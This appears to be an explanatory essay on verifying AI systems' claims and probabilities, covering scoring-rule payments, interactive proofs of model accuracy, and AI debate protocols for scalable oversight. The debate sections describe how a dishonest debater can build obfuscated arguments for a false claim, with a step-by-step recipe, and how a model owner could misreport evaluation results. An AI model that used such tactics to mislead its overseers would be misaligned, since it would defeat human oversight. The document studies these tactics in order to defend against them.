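2. Arthur tosses the three coins himself and checks whether the statement is true for that result. Let b be 1 if it is and 0 if not.
3. Arthur pays Merlin 2 − 2(q − b)².

This payment is 2 minus twice the squared error. If the true probability is p and Merlin states q, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q = p. Merlin therefore earns most, on average, by stating the true probability. If the true probability is 0.625 and he states 0.5, his expected squared error rises from 0.2344 to 0.25, and his expected payment falls from 1.531 to 1.5.

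Azar and Micali stress that Arthur does not verify the number. He learns very little from one set of tosses, because the statement comes out true 62.5% of the time under one answer and 50% under the other. He relies on Merlin wanting the money and being able to calculate the answer. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2015) describes a rational prover as one that may lie, but only to increase its payment. If a third party offered Merlin 0.05 to say 0.5, he would accept, because the lie costs him only about 0.03. In sum-check, a bribe does not weaken Arthur's protection, because the bound of 3/101 holds whatever the prover wants.

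The payment also gives Merlin little reason to be precise. An error of 0.01 in the probability lowers his expected payment by 0.0002. With 100 tosses, miscounting by one lowers it by about 10⁻⁶⁰. Azar and Micali assume that Merlin has unlimited computing power, so computing the exact answer costs him nothing. A prover that had to pay for its computing would stop at a rough estimate once further accuracy cost more than it earned.

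If Arthur asks several questions in a row, Merlin might lie about the first to earn more on the later ones. Azar and Micali prevent this by shrinking the later payments until they total less than the least Merlin could lose by lying about the first. This works in theory, but if that loss is 10⁻⁶⁰, the second payment has to be about 10⁻⁶⁰ times the first.

Azar and Micali also consider payments for a whole distribution, which a verifier would need to elicit joint probabilities. For 20 yes/no questions, the usual form of the Brier rule requires summing the squares of more than a million probabilities. A logarithmic rule requires only the probability of the combination that occurred, but its penalties are unbounded. Azar and Micali prove that if the verifier can only look up probabilities, any rule with bounded payments requires it to look up more than a quarter of them. They avoid this problem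 by letting the verifier also draw a random combination from the stated distribution. The average probability of a combination drawn this way equals the sum of squares, so the verifier can use the probability of a single draw in place of the sum. It then needs to look up only two probabilities, one for the combination that occurred and one for the combination it drew.

Payment and proof also differ when the prover is mistaken. If a paid Merlin has miscounted and believes the probability is 0.5, he will report 0.5, and Arthur will learn Merlin's belief but not the true probability. Azar and Micali note that Merlin need not care about money, since their results apply to any process whose output maximises the expected reward. Training a model on a scoring rule aims to produce such a process, though in practice it may fall short of the maximum.

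### Proving how often a model is right

No simple formula describes how often a language model answers correctly, and nobody can list all the questions that people will ask it. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) study approximate proofs of how often a model is correct. Suppose a model's owner claims that 70% of its answers to a population of questions are correct. The verifier can draw questions from that population and judge the answers, but judging is expensive because it may take an expert.

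If the true rate is within a small tolerance of the claim, the verifier should accept an honest owner's proof with probability at least 2/3. If the true rate is outside a larger tolerance, the verifier should accept with probability at most 1/3, even if the owner has unlimited computing power and knows the whole population. Between the two tolerances, whose difference we call g, the verifier may accept or reject. Repeating the protocol makes both kinds of error less likely.

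The simplest version works as follows:

1. The verifier draws random questions and sends them to the owner.
2. The owner runs the model on all of them and reports which answers are correct.
3. The verifier checks that the reported rate is close to the claimed one.
4. It judges a few of the answers itself, chosen at random, and rejects if any of its verdicts differs from the owner's.

If the claim is too far off but the reported rate looks right, the owner must have misreported more than a fraction g/4 of the answers, unless the sample was unlucky. Random checks will probably find a misreported answer. By the formula that Couteau and colleagues use for the sample size, 1,988 questions are enough for g = 0.1, and the verifier has to judge only 71 answers. For g = 0.01, 198,793 questions and 716 judgements are enough. The number of questions grows like 1/g², while the number of judgements grows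 only like 1/g.

The number of answers a verifier would need to judge alone also grows like 1/g², so the owner's help greatly reduces how many true answers the verifier has to determine. The saving is much smaller than in sum-check, which replaces 10³⁰ evaluations with one, but the owner's work is feasible and neither party needs a formula for the model.

### Why the verifier must draw its own questions

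Couteau and colleagues prove that the verifier can't manage with substantially fewer questions, no matter how many rounds it talks to the owner or how many answers it judges. Suppose the true rate is 60% and the owner claims 70%. The owner can behave exactly as an honest owner would if the rate were 70%, so only the verifier's own sample can reveal that the rate is lower. Telling a 60% rate from a 70% rate takes at least as many samples as telling apart two coins with those biases.

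The bound applies when the rates are well away from 0 and 1. Claims of rates near 0 or 1 can take fewer judgments to check. If an owner claims that its model never fails, a verifier can judge 180 random answers and reject the claim if any of them is a failure. A model that fails more than 1% of the time has less than a one in six chance of passing this test.

The stronger party can therefore take over most of the judging, but it can't replace the verifier's own evidence about the population. That changes if a public program generates the questions from random numbers, because the two parties can then specify a large sample with a short seed. The stronger party generates and judges the whole sample, and the verifier regenerates only the few questions it wants to check, so it needs fewer questions and fewer judgements. The problem becomes a count over the program's possible random inputs, like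 the count over coin tosses in sum-check, though the proof is only approximate.

Several auditors can share one sample. The parties fix the model, the program and the criteria, then use a later lottery draw to select the random inputs. The owner judges the resulting answers once, and each auditor checks a few of them. All of this requires the model to stay fixed, because an owner that could change it after seeing the questions could do well on those questions and badly on others.

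### Calibration, and judges who disagree

The same method can prove calibration. The model in the opening example gave a probability of 0.9 to half of the 1,000 questions, and 45% of all the questions were both in that half and true. Since 0.45 = 0.9 × 0.5, the model is calibrated at 0.9, and proving this takes two rates and one multiplication. Probabilities that the model seldom states require more samples. If it says 0.99 on only 1% of questions, an error of 0.05 in the frequency there changes the overall rate by 0.0005. The tolerance therefore has to shrink by a factor of 100, which multiplies the protocol's sample size by 10,000.

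Couteau and colleagues also handle averages of scores that lie between 0 and 1, by comparing each score with a random threshold and counting how often the score reaches it. Squared error, suitably rounded, is such a score, so an owner could prove that its model's average squared error is about 0.15. A verifier whose own average squared error is 0.24 on the same population would then have a reason to adopt the model's probabilities on that population.

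So far the two parties have given the same verdict on every answer, but human judges often differ. For this case, Couteau and colleagues use a protocol that resembles sum-check. Suppose the owner claims that 1,400 of 2,000 answers are correct, but the verifier would accept only 1,200, a surplus of 200. The owner divides the answers into two halves and states how many are correct in each, and the two numbers must add up to 1,400. The verifier picks a half at random and the owner divides it again in the same way, until one answer is left. Dividing the answers can't remove the surplus, so the last answer carries an average surplus of 200/2,000 = 0.1. The verifier's verdict on it therefore contradicts the owner's at least 10% of the time.

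Honest judges produce some contradictions too, so the verifier repeats the descent and rejects only if contradictions are too frequent. If the two parties' scores differ by κ on average, this works when g is greater than 2κ. For judges who disagree on 3% of answers, g must therefore be above 0.06. The protocol assumes κ is known to be this small and does not check it. It certifies the rate according to the owner's judges, and the verifier may not consider those the right judges.

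### The distribution is part of the claim

Suppose x₁ and x₂ stand for the two houses passing the bill in the earlier example, and x₃ for a court imposing the same rule. The proof of 0.625 treats all three as independent fair coins. If the houses always vote the same way, the rule takes effect with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Every step of the proof is still correct, but a verifier that adopts 0.625 underestimates the probability by 0.125.

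If Merlin knows how the houses vote, he might believe the probability is 0.75 and still honestly prove 0.625, because the proof is about the coins. Paying Merlin may not reveal his belief either. If Arthur tosses the coins himself and bases the payment on the result, Merlin expects to earn the most by saying 0.625. To get Merlin to say 0.75, Arthur would have to base the payment on what the houses and the court actually do.

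Couteau and colleagues describe the same limitation for computer-generated questions. Let τ be the largest difference between any event's probability in the generated population and its probability in the real one. A rate certified on generated questions is off by at most τ for real ones. For a conditional rate, the error is at most 2τ/(β − τ), where β is how often the condition holds among the generated questions. With τ = 0.02, this bound is 0.083 if the condition holds half the time. If it holds 5% of the time, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing. The protocols do not measure τ, and measuring it may require a lot of real data.

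A model's conditional probabilities may not come from any single distribution. If a model's answers imply that A makes B more likely but that B makes A less likely, no joint distribution fits them. A computer can easily check whether some joint distribution fits two short tables of conditional probabilities. Emerson (2026), in *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions*, proves that this check becomes intractable when the probabilities are calculated by compact circuits, which can describe neural networks. Emerson also shows that, under a standard assumption, some compatible pairs of conditional distributions have a joint distribution with no compact description. A verifier might therefore be unable to write down the distribution behind a model's probabilities even when they are consistent.

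Couteau and colleagues report that Paradise, Richardson, Bengio and Goldwasser (2026) designed a proof system for the first of these problems. With a prover's help, a verifier with limited computing power can check that a model's conditional probabilities are approximately consistent with some joint distribution. Like Kato's test, the system does not show that the probabilities are accurate.

Sum-check can sometimes prove the answer to a mathematical question, such as that a formula is never true, and the verifier then assigns probability 0. But if a model gives an unproved conjecture a probability of 0.7, there is no agreed set of coin tosses to count. The model may have drawn on similar conjectures, partial arguments and special cases. Someone would have to turn that evidence into a distribution before a prover could prove anything about it, and the verifier would have to judge for itself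 whether the distribution represented the evidence fairly.

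## Debate in which one side assigns the probabilities

To run sum-check, a verifier needs a formula that it can evaluate at any point, and human judgement has no such formula. For example, someone has to read a contract and answer yes or no to whether it says what its author intended. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the best-known theorems about interactive proofs no longer hold in general when a calculation can consult human judgement. A verifier can still check such calculations by listening to two competing stronger models, because each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

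### Splitting an argument until a person can judge it

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In recursive debate, one model, Alice, gives an answer and supports it with a few subclaims. The other, Bob, disputes one of them. Alice supports that one with smaller subclaims, and they continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly. Alice wins if the person accepts that claim, and Bob wins otherwise.

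*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. Bob says one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step, and Bob disputes her claim about a library it uses. She quotes the library's documentation, and he replies that the company's machines run a different version. A person can look up the version number without understanding the program.

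If every claim splits into ten and the debate goes six levels deep, the person judges one claim out of a million. Irving and his co-authors proved that, with perfect play, a judge with limited computing power could settle any question that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation takes exponentially long. But perfect play requires Bob to know which subclaim is false, and finding out may take more computation than any real model can do.

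### Flaws that neither side can find

Alice and Bob are shown the product of two 300-digit primes, but not the primes themselves. Both can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime anyway. She divides the candidates for its smaller factor into ten equally plausible ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten subclaims is false, and Bob doesn't know which. If he challenges a true one, Alice wins.

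This is an obfuscated argument. Both sides know that it contains a flaw, and neither can locate the flaw with feasible effort.

The judge can't solve the problem by rejecting every argument that Bob says must contain an error, even though he can't find it. Bob's own case rests on a long proof that the primality test works, and Alice can make the same complaint about that proof. The judge would then have to reject good arguments along with bad ones.

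Beth Barnes, working with Christiano and others, ran into this in 2020 when people debated physics problems involving icebergs, circular train tracks and balls on strings. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. As far as the team could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every problem they were studying. They had not systematically shown these arguments to other experts, so one of them might have found some of the flaws.

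They also sketched a general recipe for defending a false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that she thinks is as likely to be true as false, then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Because F is false, exactly one of these claims is wrong, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. She can split each claim again with a new statement, and after ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. Someone who checks one at random has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing wrong.

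When debaters state probabilities, a judge who favours whoever gave the higher probability to what actually happened rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 98% chance, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99%, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. The team replaced this rule with a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. They also let debaters state conditional probabilities. A debater who knew that A and B couldn't both be true, but not which was false, could then give A 50%, and give B 0% if A was true.

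### Writing out the whole argument

One way to prevent obfuscation is to stop splitting claims into subclaims. In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, Alice writes out her entire argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob checks the steps and points to one that is wrong, and the person judges only that step.

Since every step is written out, Alice can't hide a flaw behind a subclaim that nobody can resolve. The honest side needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. This kind of debate could direct a person to the one sentence that matters in a very long contract, which would be useful because misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost companies and governments millions.

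The drawback is that Alice has to write out every step of the full argument, even if there are a billion. In the programming example, she would have to document every part of the code in enough detail to answer any possible criticism in advance. In a recursive debate, she would spell out only the parts that Bob challenged.

### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, the subject of the 2025 paper, still splits a claim into subclaims. Bob now assigns probabilities to the subclaims instead of having to find the false one, and Alice has to show where his probabilities are wrong. The steps below follow the corrected version of July 2026.

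Before the debate, both sides accept a rule for combining subclaims, such as "all must be true" or "most must be true". They also fix the number of levels, d, and a limit, ρ, on how sensitive an argument may be to errors in its subclaims.

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob states a probability p that the answer is yes. A trusted random draw says "yes" with probability p, and Alice earns a small initial reward if it matches her answer.
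2. Alice says whether p is too low or too high.
3. She splits the claim into q subclaims.
4. Bob gives a joint distribution over the 2^q combinations of true and false subclaims.
5. A random draw from Bob's distribution picks one combination. The agreed rule turns it into a result, which is 1 if the claim would be true and 0 if it would be false. If Alice said "too low", she earns (result − p) times a weight. If she said "too high", she earns (p − result) times the weight. Bob's reward is always the negative of hers.
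6. Alice picks one subclaim. Its probability under Bob's distribution becomes the new p, the weight grows by a factor of ρ, and they return to step 2.
7. After d levels, the claim is simple enough for a person, whose verdict replaces the result of the random draw.

At every level except the last, the reward depends on whether Bob's probabilities for the subclaims fit his earlier probability for the whole claim. At the last level, it depends on how his probability compares with human judgement. Alice gains from an error only if she knows its direction. At the last level, a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence for the person to judge, so she can't tailor it to the path the debate took.

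### Ten subclaims, one of them false

Suppose Alice's conclusion requires all ten of her subclaims to be true, but exactly one is false and neither model can identify it. Bob should give each subclaim a probability of 0.9, since nine in ten are true, but the conclusion has probability 0. If he treated the subclaims as independent, as one party did with the two houses' votes on the bill, he would give the conclusion a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

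A joint distribution solves this. Bob gives a probability of 0.1 to each of the ten combinations with exactly one false subclaim, and 0 to the other 1,014. Each subclaim then has a 0.9 probability of being true, and the probability that all ten are true is 0.

Alice can't gain from this. Every random draw contains a false subclaim, so the result is always 0, which is what Bob predicted. If she picks a subclaim and says that 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average she gains 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. To do better, she would have to know something about where the flaw is. In ordinary recursive debate, where Bob has to guess which subclaim is false, she would have won with the same argument nine times in ten.

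### The mistake in the first version

In the 2025 version, Bob went through the subclaims in order, giving each a probability conditional on the outcomes randomly drawn for the earlier ones. This also defines a joint distribution. But the debate then carried forward the conditional probability of whichever subclaim Alice picked, and compared it with whether that subclaim was true.

In the example with ten subclaims, if the draw has made the first nine true, Bob has to give the tenth a probability of 0, because he knows that they can't all be true. But the tenth is true nine times in ten, so Alice can pick it, say that 0 is too low, and earn 0.9 on average. If the draw has made an earlier subclaim false, Bob has to give every later one a probability of 1. Alice can pick one of those, say that 1 is too high, and earn 0.1 on average.

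So Alice profits in every case from an argument she knows is flawed, even though she doesn't know where the flaw is. Bob could prevent this by giving each subclaim a probability of 0.9 regardless of the earlier results in the draw. But the conclusion would then be true in 35% of draws, although he had given it a probability of 0, and Alice would profit from that mismatch.

In the corrected version, the debate continues with Bob's overall probability for the chosen subclaim, which is 0.9 regardless of the draw's result. The draw is used only to compare his probabilities for the subclaims, taken together, with his probability for the conclusion.

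### What an honest prover can count on

Small errors in the subclaims can add up to a large error in the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, under any joint distribution where each subclaim has the wrong truth value with probability at most e, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρe.

Suppose a conclusion holds if most of 99 published papers support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of the 66, about a quarter, would have to be wrong to reverse it. So if the conclusion is certain to be wrong, the average probability of error across the 66 papers is at least about 1/4, and ρ is about 4. If a conclusion needs all of ten subclaims, one error is enough to reverse it. The conclusion can then be certain to be wrong even if each subclaim has only a 1/10 probability of being wrong, so ρ is 10. Scientists who combine many studies apply a similar test when they drop each study in turn to see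 whether the overall result still holds.

The completeness guarantee assumes that Alice's argument is ρ-stable and that she knows the right answer to every subclaim in it. An honest Alice then has an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), on a scale where the last level has weight 1. This holds against any Bob, however much computing power he has.

To see why, let e be Bob's error on the current claim, e′ his largest error on any of its subclaims, and w the weight. Alice knows the truth, so she names the right direction. By stability, the draw gives the wrong result with probability at most ρe′, so she expects to earn at least

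w(e − ρe′).

Alice then picks the subclaim with error e′. The weight there is ρw, so she expects to earn at least ρw(e′ − ρe″), where e″ is Bob's largest error one level further down. When we add this to the amount from the level above, −wρe′ and +ρwe′ cancel. The same happens at each level until the last, where the person gives the right verdict and nothing is subtracted. Alice therefore expects to earn at least the first weight times Bob's first error, however he spreads his errors over the later levels.

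If Bob gives her correct answer a probability of 0, she earns at least the first weight, 1/ρ^d. If he gives it a probability of 1, she earns the initial reward, 1/ρ^(d+1), which is smaller. For a probability in between, she earns at least a mixture of the two.

An honest Alice can lose this protection if her argument is less stable than the chosen ρ requires. Suppose ρ is 4 and she has a correct proof in ten parts of ten steps each, with every step necessary. If Bob accepts her answer, she earns 1/4³, or about 0.016. He could instead deny it and spread his doubt evenly, giving each part a probability of 0.9 and each step 0.99. His probabilities would be consistent, so she would earn nothing until the person confirmed one step, and then only 0.01. Bob would therefore lose less by denying the correct answer than by accepting it.

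With ρ set to 10, he would lose only 0.001 by admitting it, so he would have no reason to lie. But Alice's guaranteed reward would then be a thousandth of the maximum, and training would have to rely on a very weak signal.

### What a dishonest prover can gain

The soundness guarantee limits what Alice can earn by lying, and it requires neither stability nor subclaims that anyone can resolve. For any strategy of hers, some Bob holds her average reward to at most

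(fraction of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η can be as small as we like if Bob computes enough. The average is over a reference distribution of questions. Suppose an honest argument exists for every question and η is 1% of the guaranteed reward. Against such a Bob, an Alice who wants to earn as much as an honest one can be wrong on at most 1% of questions.

The proof constructs a Bob whose probabilities Alice can't tell from the truth. It adjusts them step by step, as in the construction for outcome indistinguishability, using Alice's ways of profiting as the tests. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a limited number of adjustments is enough, so the finished Bob is not too complicated.

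Nobody could carry out these adjustments, because each one compares Bob's probabilities with the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find him by other means. Which Bob is suitable also depends on Alice's strategy, so if she changes it, Bob may have to change too. The outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one side commits to a strategy, knowing that the other will then choose the best reply.

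Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could tell from Alice's average reward whether training had worked. If honest arguments were unavailable, her reward would fall below the known threshold. But the test only works if Bob is well trained, because a dishonest Alice could also earn a high reward against a poorly trained Bob.

### The cost of estimating

Bob may need much more computation than Alice. The bound on his size contains the factor q·2^(3q), mainly because he must represent a probability for every combination of subclaims. The table compares four kinds of argument.

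| Conclusion holds if | Subclaims (q) | ρ | Guaranteed reward, three levels | Bob's cost factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both are true | 2 | 2 | 1/16 | 128 |
| all are true | 10 | 10 | 1/10,000 | about 10¹⁰ |
| most are true, and 6 are | 9 | 3 | 1/81 | about 10⁹ |
| most are true, and 66 are | 99 | 4 | 1/256 | about 10⁹¹ |

Arguments that need every subclaim to be true save almost nothing. With ten subclaims at each of three levels, there are 1,000 claims at the bottom, and ρ³ is also 1,000. A vote among 99 papers at each level has almost a million claims at the bottom, but ρ³ is only 64. However, Bob could not write down probabilities for 2⁹⁹ combinations, so the debate cannot use the most stable of these wide arguments.

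The computation Bob needs also grows like 1/η². To be useful, η has to be well below the guaranteed reward, and for a reward of 1/256 this adds a factor of more than 65,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, which is reasonable in complexity theory because q stays fixed as the questions get longer. For models that people might actually train, these factors could determine whether the method is practical.

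### Where stable arguments could come from

Many honest arguments are chains in which every step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if each human judgement in such an argument has enough independent pieces of supporting evidence, Alice can make the argument stable by replacing each judgement with a majority vote over its evidence. John von Neumann used the same idea in 1956 to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts.

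Suppose three pieces of evidence each point to the right answer 90% of the time. The majority is right 97.2% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 90% of the time if they all rely on the same faulty instrument. In the second case, more readings from that instrument would not help.

The protocol does not check independence. Without the votes, an unstable argument puts only the honest prover at a disadvantage. With them, a mistake about independence can lead the debate to the wrong answer, because the votes no longer establish the original claim. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which announces the result, leaves open whether a person given three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent.

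### Who shares the probabilities

Someone who wanted a probability from this debate would take the one Bob states at the start. Alice answers only yes or no, and the completeness guarantee assumes she knows the answer, so it does not cover an unproved conjecture to which she would assign a probability of 0.7.

Bob's probabilities only have to be good enough that Alice can't distinguish them from the truth. Suppose she answers yes to a group of questions, 70% of her answers are right, and she can't tell which. Bob can give 0.7 to every question in the group, and she can't gain by objecting. Someone with more computing power or more evidence might be able to answer each question with certainty. If a verifier adopted Bob's probabilities, Alice couldn't improve on them, at least on average over the reference distribution.

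The weaker verifier is the person, who judges only the last step, rather than Bob, who has abilities like Alice's and may use far more computation. The person never estimates a probability for the main question and could not check Bob's joint distributions. To adopt Bob's opening probability, the person has to trust that training has produced a Bob like the one in the theorem and that the question resembles those in training.

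The person's own errors can affect every level. In a comment on the announcement, Charlie Steiner asks what happens if people always rate claims with a negative tone as improbable. Alice chooses the subclaims, so she could then force Bob either to disagree with the person or to contradict himself. Irving replies that debate is a faster way to carry out a huge evaluation made up of human judgements, so biased judgements that would spoil the full evaluation can spoil the debate too. He calls this a big issue and mentions work on protocols that could withstand some kinds of systematic error.

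### Sampling subclaims without estimating them

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) avoids the difficulty of joint distributions by no longer asking Bob how likely the subclaims are. Alice splits her claim and says which subclaims are true. Bob calculates ρ for her argument, and she loses immediately if ρ is above the limit. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, favouring those the conclusion depends on most, and they repeat the process with that subclaim. A person judges the last subclaim.

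Suppose a conclusion depends on whether most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it. Bob has about a 1/4 chance of finding one of the 17 if he picks from the 66 at random. Over three levels, he exposes a false answer with a probability of at least 1/64, so about 300 debates would expose it with 99% probability. These debates would need only 300 human judgements, even though there are almost a million claims at the bottom level. If Alice says that just 50 of the 99 papers support the conclusion, a single false claim of support would overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50. Her argument then has a ρ of 50, so she loses under any reasonable limit on ρ.

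These guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate because they hold for every question, and each side can follow the rules honestly whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for more judgements. To be right 99% of the time, Bob and the judge together need at least 0.98·ρ^d judgements in the worst case. The single-prover protocol in *How to Avoid Debate* does not overcome this limit, since one version relies on a special case of the same stability condition and the other assumes that the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern.

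The drawback of these improvements is that nobody states a probability for the answer any more. Bob's random choices reflect how much the conclusion depends on each subclaim, not how likely the subclaim is to be true. A person who follows the debates learns whether to accept the answer, but nothing in the protocol would lead them to assign it a probability such as 0.7.

### Whether obfuscation is still a problem

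Barnes praised the technical work on prover-estimator debate when it first appeared, but she did not think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments, and she found the paper's title "a bit misleading". She had always seen the problem as telling a certain kind of honest argument from dishonest ones that look the same. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but then long, delicate honest arguments fail too. She did not think the new protocol solved her original examples.

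The proof in ten parts of ten steps illustrates her objection. With ρ set to 4, Bob loses less by treating a correct proof exactly as he would an obfuscated one than by accepting it. Barnes also considered the stability condition in the first version very strong, because it required the error in a conclusion to be smaller than the largest error in its subclaims. This excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof that needs every step. The corrected version allows such arguments with a larger ρ, so the objection now concerns how much work they require. Debate still saves the least work on these arguments.

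One of Barnes's two grounds for hope is that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice. Her recipe for constructing them might not work in general, and honest debaters might usually find a compact, stable argument for what they know. She thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her own experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she also thought counterexamples were easy to find, and mentioned one from Christiano about a model that learns to translate a language without any example translations.

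The other is a protocol for determining whether the debaters could find a flaw if one existed. Mathematicians who understand a subject can often judge quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, even if a full proof would be long. Alice and Bob have no such shortcut for deciding which range contains a factor of a huge number. If a judge could distinguish these situations, a failure to find any flaw would be good evidence for the mathematicians' argument and almost no evidence for Alice's. Barnes notes that even this would not elicit all of a model's knowledge, because some of it may have no supporting argument that people can understand.

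Irving agreed with her assessment and said that the question needed experiments. He thought that most studies since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted experiments in which well-trained judges engage deeply with each debate, and she wanted to test whether they reach the right answer very reliably, a higher standard than beating a baseline by a significant margin. Jacob Pfau, who also took part in the discussion, proposed testing questions such as whether a particular textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with a judge who can't see the proof. The debaters would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and he was unsure what independent evidence would look like there.

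Asked which claims lack stable arguments, Irving said that an argument must be stable and compact, and that Alice must know how to answer its subclaims. The last requirement matters because the arithmetic behind sum-check can turn a statement into a formula with values at an enormous number of points, and each value could count as another piece of evidence. Every argument would then be stable in theory, but no real Alice could compute the values.

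Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. She could then pick a subclaim she knows to be true, say that his 0.9 is too low, and win every time. Irving answered that in the theory both models have the same heuristics, as if they were copies of one model. If Bob can also read Alice's thoughts or her context, Irving thinks she shouldn't be able to hide anything from Bob. If she is a stronger or very different model, the guarantee fails, because she can make arguments that Bob can't defend against. Irving wrote that any result of this kind needs some form of the condition that "B knows what A knows".

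Because of that condition, a weaker verifier can't take Bob's place and estimate the probabilities itself. A person or a small model doesn't know what Alice knows, so a dishonest Alice could exploit that ignorance at every level, and the verifier's probabilities would reflect only how little it knew about her argument.

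## From a list of questions to every question

Sum-check and debate each settle one question at a time. A verifier could work through a list of questions to try to match all of a model's probabilities. But two parties can agree on every question in a list and still disagree about combinations of the answers, as with the two houses voting on the bill.

Suppose both parties give each of two claims a probability of 0.5. The probability that both claims are true can then be anywhere from 0, if the claims exclude each other, to 0.5, if they are always true or false together. So the parties can agree on the probability of each claim and still differ by as much as 0.5 on the probability that both are true.

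The range is narrower for two claims that are nearly certain. If each has probability 0.9, their conjunction must have a probability between 0.8 and 0.9. But the range widens as claims are added. With ten claims at 0.9 each, the conjunction can have any probability from 0 to 0.9. It is 0 if, for example, it is certain that exactly one of the ten is false.

Ten yes/no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers. The probabilities of these combinations must add up to 1, which leaves 1,023 degrees of freedom. Agreeing on the ten marginal probabilities removes only ten of them, and also agreeing on the joint probabilities for all 45 pairs of questions still leaves 968.

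Suppose the verifier treats ten claims as independent fair coin flips. The model does the same, except that it correctly assigns probability 1 to an odd number of them being true.

| Question | Verifier | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Is the first claim true? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Are the first two both true? | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Are the first nine all true? | 1/512 | 1/512 |
| Are all ten true? | 1/1,024 | 0 |
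| Is an odd number of them true? | 0.5 | 1 |

The model and the verifier agree exactly on every question about nine or fewer of the claims. But if someone revealed the first nine answers, the model's probability for the tenth would become 0 or 1, while the verifier's would stay at 0.5.

A small tolerance doesn't solve the problem. The verifier gives each of the 1,024 combinations a probability of 1/1,024, while the model gives 1/512 to half of them and 0 to the rest. The gap on every combination is therefore less than 0.001, but the gaps add up to 0.5 on the question about odd numbers.

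### The cost of a longer list

Aaronson's bound for two people with a common prior is 1/(δε²) messages per question, or 1,000 at ε = δ = 0.1. If they discuss ten questions separately, they need at most 10,000 messages, but each discussion may fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, at least one discussion fails 65% of the time. If no two ever fail together, one of the ten could fail every time.

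To keep the total probability of failure at 0.1, the two people can allow each of the ten questions a failure probability of 0.01. Each question then takes up to 10,000 messages, for a total of up to 100,000. For M questions, the bound on the total number of messages is M²/(δε²), because both the number of discussions and the length of each grow in proportion to M.

| What they discuss | Questions | Messages, at most |
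|---|---|---|
| One claim | 1 | 1,000 |
| Ten claims | 10 | 100,000 |
| Ten claims and all their pairs | 55 | about 3 million |
| Every conjunction of the ten claims | 1,023 | about 1 billion |

They could instead state all ten estimates in every message, as a doctor and a model could for ten diagnoses. The limit is then 10,000 messages, but each contains ten numbers, so they still exchange up to 100,000 numbers. Real conversations could be much shorter than these limits.

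Even the longest list in the table would not help the verifier that hasn't learned that the number of true claims is odd. At ε = 0.1, this verifier already agrees with the model on all 1,023 conjunctions, so the conversation would end before the model had conveyed that fact.

### Many questions and many parties

Aran Nayebi, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, studies the resources needed for any number of people and AI systems to agree on any number of questions. Nayebi (2025) introduced the framework, and *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) gives the published bounds.

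There are M tasks and N agents. Each task has D possible states of the world and a function that gives every state a value from 0 to 1. For a yes/no question, the value is 1 in the states where the answer is yes and 0 in the others, so an agent's average of the function is its probability of yes. The function could also score how good an outcome is, so the framework can also cover agreement about values. The agents agree when every pair's averages differ by at most ε on every task, except with probability δ.

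The agents don't need to start with a common prior. Nayebi measures the distance between two priors, ν, by adding up the absolute differences between their probabilities for each state. If one person gives heads a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.1, they differ by 0.4 on heads and 0.4 on tails, so ν is 0.8. The largest possible distance is 2.

Three lower bounds give the number of bits that the agents must exchange in the worst case, up to a constant factor.

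| Protocols covered | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| All protocols | MN² log(1/ε) |
| Those that leave the agents' beliefs less than half as far apart as ν | MN²(ν + log(1/ε)) |
| Those in which the agents first build a common prior, and each bit changes the odds only by a limited factor | MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) |

The first bound is a serious obstacle only when M, the number of tasks, is enormous. Writing down a number to within ε takes about log(1/ε) bits, so the bound amounts to roughly one such number per task for every pair of agents. For two agents, ten tasks and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 130 bits, less than a short text message. But fifty claims have about 10¹⁵ conjunctions, and a verifier that had to agree on each of them separately would have that many tasks.

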